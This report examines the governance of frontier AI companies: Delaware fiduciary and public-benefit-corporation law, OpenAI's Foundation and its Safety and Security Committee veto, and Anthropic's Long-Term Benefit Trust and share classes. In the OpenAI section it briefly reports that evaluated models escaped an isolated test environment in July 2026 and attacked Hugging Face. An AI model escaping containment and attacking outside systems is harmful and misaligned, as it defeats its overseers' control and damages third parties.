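# Governance of frontier AI companies: boards, outside accountability, and safeguards for public infrastructure and personal data

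## Background: the companies, what they depend on, and how to judge a safeguard

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Its governance is the set of arrangements that determine who makes its decisions, whom those people answer to, and who can step in when a decision goes wrong. Much of this is ordinary company law. The companies designed some of it themselves because, as Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, they all start from the view that AI matters too much to society to be left to purely corporate incentives.

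In this report, a safeguard is a standing arrangement that lets an identifiable person or body see, challenge, stop or remedy a company's decision. A mission statement alone is not a safeguard because it gives nobody any power.

### The companies and what they draw on

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. In March 2026 it was heading toward a valuation of $852 billion after a $122 billion fundraising round, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest stock-market debut on record according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Google, which does its main AI research at Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are conventional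 listed corporations. Elon Musk's xAI merged in February 2026 with his rocket company SpaceX, which went public that June.

All of these companies need computing capacity on a scale that few industries have ever bought. Anthropic alone has disclosed commitments of about $900.9 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). The data centres that provide this capacity draw electricity from shared grids, and many draw cooling water from local supplies. Google aims to replenish 120% of the water it consumes by 2030 but replenished only 18% in 2023, according to a Fast Company opinion piece. Local effects can be more severe than the company-wide average. *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion article from Basis Point Insight, accuses xAI of furtively building a polluting supercomputer near a predominantly Black neighbourhood in Memphis,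 Tennessee.

The products also depend on personal material. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that more than 100 million people signed up for ChatGPT within two months of its launch in November 2022. People tell chatbots things they would not post in public. Image, video and voice generators can imitate a real person's face or voice, even if that person has never used the product. A company's decisions therefore affect strangers as well as customers, but company law gives direct powers to a much smaller group.

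### Boards, fiduciary duty and the power to replace directors

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for running a corporation. Most large listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. The Delaware Supreme Court has called it a "cardinal precept" that directors, not shareholders, manage the business, in a passage repeated in a lower-court opinion from the Delaware Courts.

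In practice, directors hire and fire the chief executive, approve budgets and large transactions, and leave daily business to executives. They normally act by majority vote. They can delegate most of their powers to a committee, which may consist of a single director. A safety committee can therefore hold the board's full authority over a subject or only give advice, depending on the resolution or bylaw that created it, not on its name.

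Directors are fiduciaries, meaning that they hold power on behalf of others and must use it for their benefit. Delaware law recognises two main fiduciary duties, which directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), the board of a conventional company may consider workers, customers or neighbours only so far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests.

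Courts enforce the duty of care leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess an honest decision by directors who have no personal stake in it, unless they were grossly negligent in informing themselves. A company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, may also exempt directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Fiduciary duty is therefore a much stronger check on directors who enrich themselves than on directors who make bad decisions.

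That makes the power to replace directors at least as important as the power to sue them. By default, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without cause. Directors cannot remove one another, as the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, reaffirmed in 2010 (Mondaq, *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*). Two exceptions matter for AI companies. Where directors serve staggered terms, stockholders can normally remove them only for cause. And where a charter gives one class of stock the right to elect its own directors, only that class can remove those directors without cause.

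In young companies, investors usually have the power to choose directors. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in start-ups, ask for board seats and special shares in return for their money, and often end up with most of the votes. Fan and Nguyen cite a lawsuit over NetScaler, a start-up where one venture firm came to own 60% and the founder kept 3%. Delaware law lets companies give this power to others, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's.

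### The public benefit corporation

Both companies are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Delaware created the form in 2013. Few publicly traded companies are PBCs; examples include the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear maker Warby Parker, according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*.

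The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a company of this type to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity.

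Under the balancing duty in Section 365(a), the board must manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not weight or rank these interests, so a board that gives the public purpose a little weight and the stockholders a great deal still appears to meet the duty. OpenAI's charter departs from this default in one area, safety and security, where its directors must consider only the mission.

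At least once every two years, every PBC must give its stockholders a statement covering the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore judges the company by standards it chose itself. A charter or bylaw may require the report to be public, more frequent, or certified by a third party, but the statute does not. No law requires an independent audit of the mission either, although some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies' social and environmental practices.

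Section 367 lets stockholders sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million on the day the suit begins. By contrast, the Open Casebook on corporate law explains that a stockholder in a conventional corporation can bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf, however few shares that person holds.

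Anthropic's figures show how much the second half of that rule matters. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company is worth about $30 billion. The lesser amount is plainly $2 million, and at the offer price of $83 a share that comes to

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares,

or roughly one part in 750,000 of the company. Investors may pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would be enough. The number moves with the market: at $166 a share, half as many would do. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, and until it does the 2% rule applies in full. At $852 billion, that means about $17 billion of stock. Listing on an exchange cuts the price of a lawsuit by a factor of thousands, which is an odd result for a law about public purpose, since it has nothing to do with how many people a company affects.

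Customers, neighbours of a data centre and people whose faces have been copied cannot sue under this scheme unless they own stock, because section 367 gives the right to sue only to stockholders. Section 365(b) poses a more fundamental obstacle: directors owe no duty to a person because of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because of any interest that the company's conduct materially affects. The board must therefore weigh a neighbour's interests, but it owes the neighbour no duty to do so. Buying shares later is unlikely to help, since a derivative plaintiff must generally have held stock when the disputed decision was made. A resident who bought $2 million of shares after the board approved the data centre would probably fail for that reason. These people may have claims under other law, such as pollution, privacy or consumer law, but the corporate form adds nothing to those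 claims.

### What a court has made of it

Even a large stockholder faces a second barrier. Under the safe harbour in section 365(b), a director who makes a balancing decision meets all fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, the director has no personal interest in it, and it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The Court of Chancery gave this clause its first extensive interpretation on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Early in 2025, MPower was about to breach the terms of its debts. Two existing lenders offered $20 million of new money in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. Full conversion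 would raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. The chief executive and the company's lawyers had recommended a vote, and holders of more than half the stock objected to the deal and demanded one. The board did not hold a vote, and a committee of three independent directors approved the deal. Stockholders with roughly 30% of the company sued.

The plaintiffs lost before trial. In a conventional company they could have relied on the *Revlon* rule, under which directors who sell control must seek the best price for stockholders. Vice Chancellor Cook held that this duty cannot bind PBC directors, because pursuing price alone would contradict their duty to balance competing interests. The safe harbour then defeated the rest of the case. The plaintiffs conceded that the three directors were independent and challenged only the search for a better price. The judge suggested that a complaint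 would have to show that directors unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three interests. To fail the "sound judgment" test, the company would have had to give something away for nothing.

Gibson Dunn's lawyers rightly warn against reading too much into the ruling. It came at the pleading stage, after the plaintiffs had made damaging concessions and had not first used their right to inspect the company's books. An appeal could change it. The court also left open whether judges should test the reasonableness of a PBC board's balancing when it sells control. National Law Review's *Delaware Court Confirms- PBC Directors Need Not Maximize Shareholder Value* stresses this gap in its advice to founders. The plaintiffs also wanted more money for their shares and were not defending a public purpose. We can only guess how a court would treat stockholders who accused an AI company's directors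 of neglecting humanity.

The wording of the safe harbour nonetheless suggests that it protects an informed, disinterested board whether the board puts mission ahead of profit or profit ahead of mission. Michael Dorff and Tyler Whitmer made this point in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (2025), a year before the ruling, when OpenAI was still negotiating its restructuring. They wrote that Delaware law lets a PBC's board choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit picked the directors. The PBC form permits but does not require a board to put its mission first. That permission has some value because it gives legal cover to directors who want to delay a product for safety's sake. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic tells investors that its purpose may lead it to postpone or abandon opportunities at their expense.

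Lévesque goes further, arguing that the leading companies, whatever their legal form, end up putting money first whenever their goals conflict, because training and running models costs so much that they must keep investors willing to fund them. The financial pressure is real, as Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But the claim is probably too sweeping, since OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model on September 28, 2026 amid security concerns. We can't tell much from one cancelled release about whether legal form played a part. A PBC can also drop that form more easily than it once could, because since 2020 Delaware has not required a supermajority of stockholders to approve the change.

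### A scale for judging safeguards

The balancing duty is legally binding, but most of the people it concerns cannot enforce it. A maturity scale is a better way to judge the duty than a label of "strong" or "weak" or a list of the companies that have it, both of which would hide the enforcement problem.

The idea comes from software engineering. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense wanted a way to tell which contractors could deliver software reliably. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which the department funded, developed the capability maturity model and published it in 1991. The model grades how an organisation works, not any single program, and it has five levels. At the first, "initial", work is improvised and success depends on talented individuals. At "repeatable", managers track cost and schedule well enough to repeat earlier successes. At "defined",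 the whole organisation follows a documented process. At "managed", it measures the process and the product in numbers, and at "optimizing" it uses those measurements to keep improving. A team at the first level may still write an excellent program, but it has no good reason to expect that the next one will be excellent too.

The same is true of a company that makes one responsible decision but has no arrangement that makes the next one likely. The scale below adapts the ladder from the software model, but its five steps are this reference's own and not an established standard. With each step up, a safeguard depends less on the company's goodwill. "Outsider" here means anyone the company's management neither employs nor controls.

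| Step | What must be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | The company has announced the safeguard and can drop it at will | Google DeepMind's stated mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" |
| Binding | A law, charter, contract or order obliges the company to keep to it | The PBC balancing duty |
| Checked by an outsider | An outsider examines whether the company complies | Third-party certification of a PBC, which Delaware allows but does not require |
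| Enforceable by an outsider | An outsider can compel compliance, for instance through a court or a regulator | A suit by holders of $2 million of a listed PBC's stock |
| Used and tested | Someone has exercised the power in a real dispute, with a known result | *Drakes Landing*, in which the directors won |

A safeguard can reach a higher step on the ladder without meeting every step below it. For example, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty even though nobody is required to check whether the company is meeting it. The step a safeguard reaches also depends on the person concerned. The duty is enforceable for an investor with $2 million of Anthropic stock, but only binding for a family living beside a data centre. The last step concerns evidence rather than success, because a power that someone has used and lost with is better understood than one that has never been used.

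Five questions help place a safeguard on the scale: who holds it, what they can see, what they can stop, who can remove them, and whether anyone has used it. By these measures, the stockholder suit looks weak. Investors above the threshold hold it. They can see the two-yearly statement, the company's public filings, and any internal records they can obtain by formal demand. They can't stop anything themselves and must persuade a judge. Nobody can dismiss a stockholder, but directors can shrink a stockholder's stake, as MPower's board showed by approving a deal that would leave everyone except the two lenders with about 15% of the company. As for use, the first substantial ruling came only in July 2026.

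The fifth question can also change the answer to the others. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again and only one of the previous directors remained on the board. The directors had the legal power to remove a chief executive, but they could not keep him out when most of the staff were ready to leave.

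## OpenAI: a charitable foundation that appoints the company's board

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The nonprofit, a charity founded in 2015, had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on that board, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The directors formally owed investors very little, but Altman was back within five days.

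Investors then put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a business in which investors could own shares with no cap on profits. That December OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business, with the nonprofit as a minority stockholder that gave money to health care, education and science. More than 50 California organisations petitioned the state's attorney general to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object. In May 2025 it gave up the plan to end nonprofit control, and on October 28, 2025 it completed a restructuring on terms that both offices had negotiated.

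The nonprofit's board has less power under the new design than it had in 2023. The nonprofit gave up general control of the business but kept a veto on safety and security and the power to choose the company's directors. Its remaining power is probably easier to use, because holding back a model is much less disruptive than dismissing the chief executive, and hundreds of employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over a late launch.

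### Ownership and control

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the deal closed the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds those shares, and it can also remove directors.

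Only the appointing power is exclusive. The company's charter also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out. (Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers and advocates, one of them a former OpenAI employee.) At the closing percentages such a vote would have been hard to win against the Foundation. Everyone else held 74% of the shares, so they would have needed

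66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 90%

of their own votes. Microsoft could have blocked them by siding with the Foundation, and the Foundation would have filled the empty seats anyway.

Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warn investors that the Foundation could sell its ordinary shares at any time and still control the board. It would still appoint the directors, but it would lose its 26% of the vote on removing them, and the other stockholders would then need far less unity to dismiss a third of the board each year. The ordinary shares therefore matter to control, and each new funding round dilutes them.

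The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells the business, amends its governance guidelines or creates new stock with votes on directors. These vetoes protect the company's structure but don't cover ordinary business, so it can sign a computing contract worth billions without the Foundation's approval. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N stock.

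The nonprofit gave up its old powers for a larger stake in the business, which rose from a reported 2% or so in 2023 to 26%. It lost its claim to all profits above a cap on investors' returns and its right to decide how OpenAI uses artificial general intelligence. It also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the target is about $5 trillion before dilution. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed where the public might need caution, and that it could bias decisions about releasing models. OpenAI presents the incentive as a benefit because it ties the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term value. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't judge how strong the incentive is.

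### The mission-only rule and the committee

On safety and security, OpenAI's charter replaces directors' usual duty to balance interests with a rule that they consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain considers this the most important term that the attorneys general won, and it goes well beyond what Delaware requires of any other company.

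The rule excludes financial considerations but does not rank caution above speed, a limit its supporters tend to overlook. A director who sincerely believes that wide release makes AI safer can vote for release and comply fully. OpenAI's leaders hold something close to that belief. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the safer future is one in which power is "broadly distributed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The charter also leaves "safety and security" undefined, as Aguilar and Bracy note, so the directors largely decide when the rule applies.

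The Safety and Security Committee is meant to apply the rule to particular models. It took its present form in September 2024 with four members, whom The Decoder lists: Zico Kolter, the chair, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Under the memorandum, it remains a committee of the Foundation, not of the company, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch.

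Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive. The other three original members sit on it. They owe a duty to the mission when they meet as the committee, and on most other matters they must also weigh stockholders' interests. The committee's authority comes from a written consent that the Foundation's board signed on September 15, 2024. The board could presumably amend the consent, and would have to warn California's attorney general of any material change but would not need permission. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI has published neither the consent nor the contract, so the public does not know the exact scope of the committee's veto, the strongest in the structure.

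### What the attorneys general can demand

The California memorandum is a contract between the state and the nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a parallel Statement of No Objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises. The terms are nearly identical. Between them the two offices can insist on the following:

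- Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet them twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter, with timely information about operations.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or any weakening of the Class N rights. California also gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state. A notice that omits material facts does not count as filed.
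- The attorneys general can hire experts to review those transactions, and the Foundation pays.
- Within a year of the deal, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter had to sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission, which is more than Delaware law requires.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, although the board itself decides who qualifies.

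An outsider can enforce these commitments. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Someone who owns no shares can therefore go to court over the mission, which public benefit corporation law does not allow.

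The powers are narrower than they first appear. The 21-day notice gives the two offices time to sue but no veto. It covers only corporate changes, so neither office has a right to see a model's test results before OpenAI releases it. The promise of timely information also seems to have helped little after the events of July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in September and sued the Foundation and the company in November, complaining that OpenAI had answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The reported claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which apply to any business, and not on a breach of the memorandum.

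### One release, from evidence to possible veto

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is an example of how a model reaches release. After running its own tests, OpenAI announced in early August that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, OpenAI had to slow development until stronger safeguards were in place.

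OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, judges whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

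Management then briefs the Safety and Security Committee on the results. The committee can formally request a delay, require particular safeguards or refuse the release. It can also ask for more data, which itself delays a launch. If the company went ahead regardless, the Foundation could enforce its contract or replace the directors. If the Foundation did nothing, an attorney general could argue in court that its directors had failed in their duty to the mission. Nobody has had to go that far. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra two days after the Critical designation, having strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity.

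The framework everyone was applying was still incomplete. OpenAI had planned to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical without doing so and was improvising. OpenAI had promised on August 18 to update the framework, which is a voluntary policy. In May 2026 the company published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law. Unlike the voluntary policy, this document can bring penalties if OpenAI breaches it, but it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level in certain fields.

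### The halting power in use

The best evidence of what the committee does comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused them of abandoning the nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in a federal court in California in spring 2026. Kolter testified on May 12 that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He also said that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that nobody had pushed back.

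The committee has used its power and got its way, which puts it on the top step of the maturity scale, but only just. Kolter did not say publicly which models it delayed, for how long or why, and an unopposed request is weak evidence of what would happen if management refused. The trial did not change the structure. In September 2026, four months after Kolter's testimony, the Foundation still held its Class N stock and its power over the company's board.

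In the most visible halt so far, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, three weeks after releasing its predecessor. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) traces the decision to concerns that the company's researchers raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent without enough protection against unauthorised behaviour. NPR's account does not mention the committee, which does not appear to have been behind the decision. The delay may reflect well on OpenAI's internal culture, but it isn't evidence that the Foundation's veto works.

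A halt on releases would also not have stopped the worst incident of the year, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. In July 2026 they escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 and advised that stopping it "was not required". The company patched a server that the agents had crashed, then resumed the tests on July 7. The committee's remit covers "model development", so it could have intervened had it known. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. After the attack, OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

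### The first year of the Foundation's board

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed each of the twenty commitments. It rated five as compliant, including the committee's halting power, and eight as "presumed compliant", usually because nothing public contradicted them. It judged three potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the company's duty to supply the Foundation with staff and resources, and the independence of the board. The rest were partial, uncertain or not yet due. The eight presumptions are perhaps the most important result, because they mean that an informed and motivated outsider could not check two-fifths of the agreement.

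The commitment on separate directors was the easiest for outsiders to check. At the time of the deal, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this would keep mission and commercial success together and "avoid fragmented governance". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, joined both boards in July 2026.

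On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field, and is a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards. The appointment brought the Foundation's board to eleven directors, two of whom do not sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

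The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, grudgingly passes that result, saying OpenAI met the minimum requirement "but not the intent". The publisher appears to be EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups to which Aguilar and Bracy belong. The Report Card refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its publisher's own, and Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced a letter from the coalition to Bonta that month with the same complaint about independent oversight. The Report Card describes Christiano's appointment as a last-minute public relations move. "Last-minute" is harsh, since the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, and someone well known for worrying about AI catastrophe was not the obvious choice for a company that wanted a quiet board.

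Their argument about board overlap is harder to dismiss. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve the company they are supposed to supervise. Six votes make a majority, so those nine can outvote the other two, Christiano and Kolter, on anything that comes before the full board, including appointments. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over appointments chiefly protects those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

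Personal investments add to the problem. The Report Card points to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, the president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. D'Angelo was one of the committee's original members. Russell reported in May, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, that the coalition had asked Bonta to investigate the contract.

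Critics of the Foundation's staffing have the facts mostly right but slightly misstate the law. The Report Card claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee. The memorandum instead requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had its own chief executive or anyone working full time on oversight of the company. If it has no such staff, the Foundation has not used its power to get them from the company. Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial suggests why. Asked about safety staff, he described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety".

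OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, and the deletion has caused more alarm than it deserves. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed it and interpreted the changes in Fortune (2026) as a sign that profit now ranks above the safety of OpenAI's products. The Report Card repeats the charge under its safety heading. But the memorandum ties the directors to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the tax form does not alter. Delaware's attorney general described the founding mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. The deletion is fair evidence of how OpenAI likes to present itself, but the Report Card's complaint that the company dissolved four safety teams in about two years is more substantial.

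The next test of the arrangement will be OpenAI's stock-market listing. The company filed paperwork in June 2026 but now expects to go public in 2027, and its latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, according to Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive the listing. The memorandum gives some protection, because any amendment weakening Class N would need the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general. Aguilar and Bracy want the federal securities regulator to make OpenAI explain the risks to investors. They also object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Jennings did hire an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, but California relied on OpenAI's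 representation that the terms were fair.

### Data centres and likeness

The memorandum does not contain the words "data centre", "electricity", "water", "likeness" or "privacy". It covers OpenAI's physical presence only in a preamble about jobs and tax revenue and a commitment to keep the company's headquarters in California. Its closest reference to the people OpenAI's products affect is one sentence in which the company promises to keep mitigating risks "to teens and others".

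The committee could still consider likeness, because the phrase "safety and security" is undefined and Kolter reads it broadly. He told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune (2025) published, that the committee's concerns go beyond existential threats to "the entire swath" of safety issues. The article gives the example of a chatbot that harms people's mental health. On that reading, the committee could refuse to release a video generator that copied real people's faces without consent. But this would be at the committee's discretion, and a person whose face was copied could not require it to act or even to reply.

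Data centres are much harder to fit within the committee's remit, because safety and security in "model development and deployment" does not naturally cover a decision to build in a town with little water. The attorneys general could raise the subject at a quarterly meeting, but the memorandum gives them nothing specific to enforce. OpenAI instead treats both deepfakes and data centres as matters of public policy. The agenda it published in June has headings for deepfakes and for infrastructure and energy (OpenAI, 2026). Those positions are on the lowest step of the scale, and the Foundation's veto does not back them.

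## Anthropic: an independent trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to hold the company to its mission, and gave it a growing right to elect and remove directors, which now covers most of the board. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust cannot refuse the release of a model. The trustees must rely on the directors they elect for anything else they want from the company.

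Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit corporation form does not make directors answerable to the public or give them a reason to serve it. The company designed the trust to do both, through trustees who have no financial stake in the business. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the designers wrote that the company regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". Anthropic then had about 300 employees, and the trust elected one of its five directors. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of seven.

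### Five classes of stock

Anthropic priced its offering of 980 million shares on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The charter that came with the listing divides the common stock into five classes. The public could buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The description of rights below draws on Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), a draft prospectus dated November 17, and on Zinner's (2026) account of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

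| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
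| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

The founders' votes far exceed their ownership. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation implies

$1.5 trillion ÷ $83 ≈ 18.1 billion shares.

The seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly 9% of the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon and Google together own 28% but have no general vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2% before the listing, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without Class F, the founders would have become a small minority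 on the day the company listed. They would keep the 50.1% even if they sold most of their shares.

### Three contests

Anthropic's founders can fill the three board seats decided by the general vote even if every other stockholder objects, because Class F alone outvotes all the Class A shares together. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reported that Anthropic warns investors they cannot change the result of such an election "regardless of how they vote". The founders do not all need to agree, because Founder LLC decides by majority, so four of its seven members control the whole 50.1% of the general vote. The four smallest founder holdings add up to about 5% of the company, so people who own that much stock can choose three of the seven directors. Only the trust can fill the other four seats.

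A hostile bid for Anthropic would fail. In a hostile bid, a buyer offers to buy shares directly from stockholders without the board's approval, then uses the votes to replace the directors. A buyer who acquired every Class A share in Anthropic would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any directors. Buying out Amazon and Google as well would give the buyer all the company's economic value but no more votes, because their Class N shares would generally convert to Class A on the sale and join the same 49.9%. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic tells investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult.

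Under Delaware law, a merger ordinarily requires approval from both the board, where the trust's directors have the majority, and the stockholders, where the founders have the majority of votes. A friendly sale would therefore need the support of both groups.

An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, in December 2023, that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. The prospectus does not give it that power either, as NDTV Profit reported. To replace the chief executive, the trustees would have to work through the board by removing any of their directors who opposed the change, electing others who favoured it, and relying on their four directors to outvote the other three.

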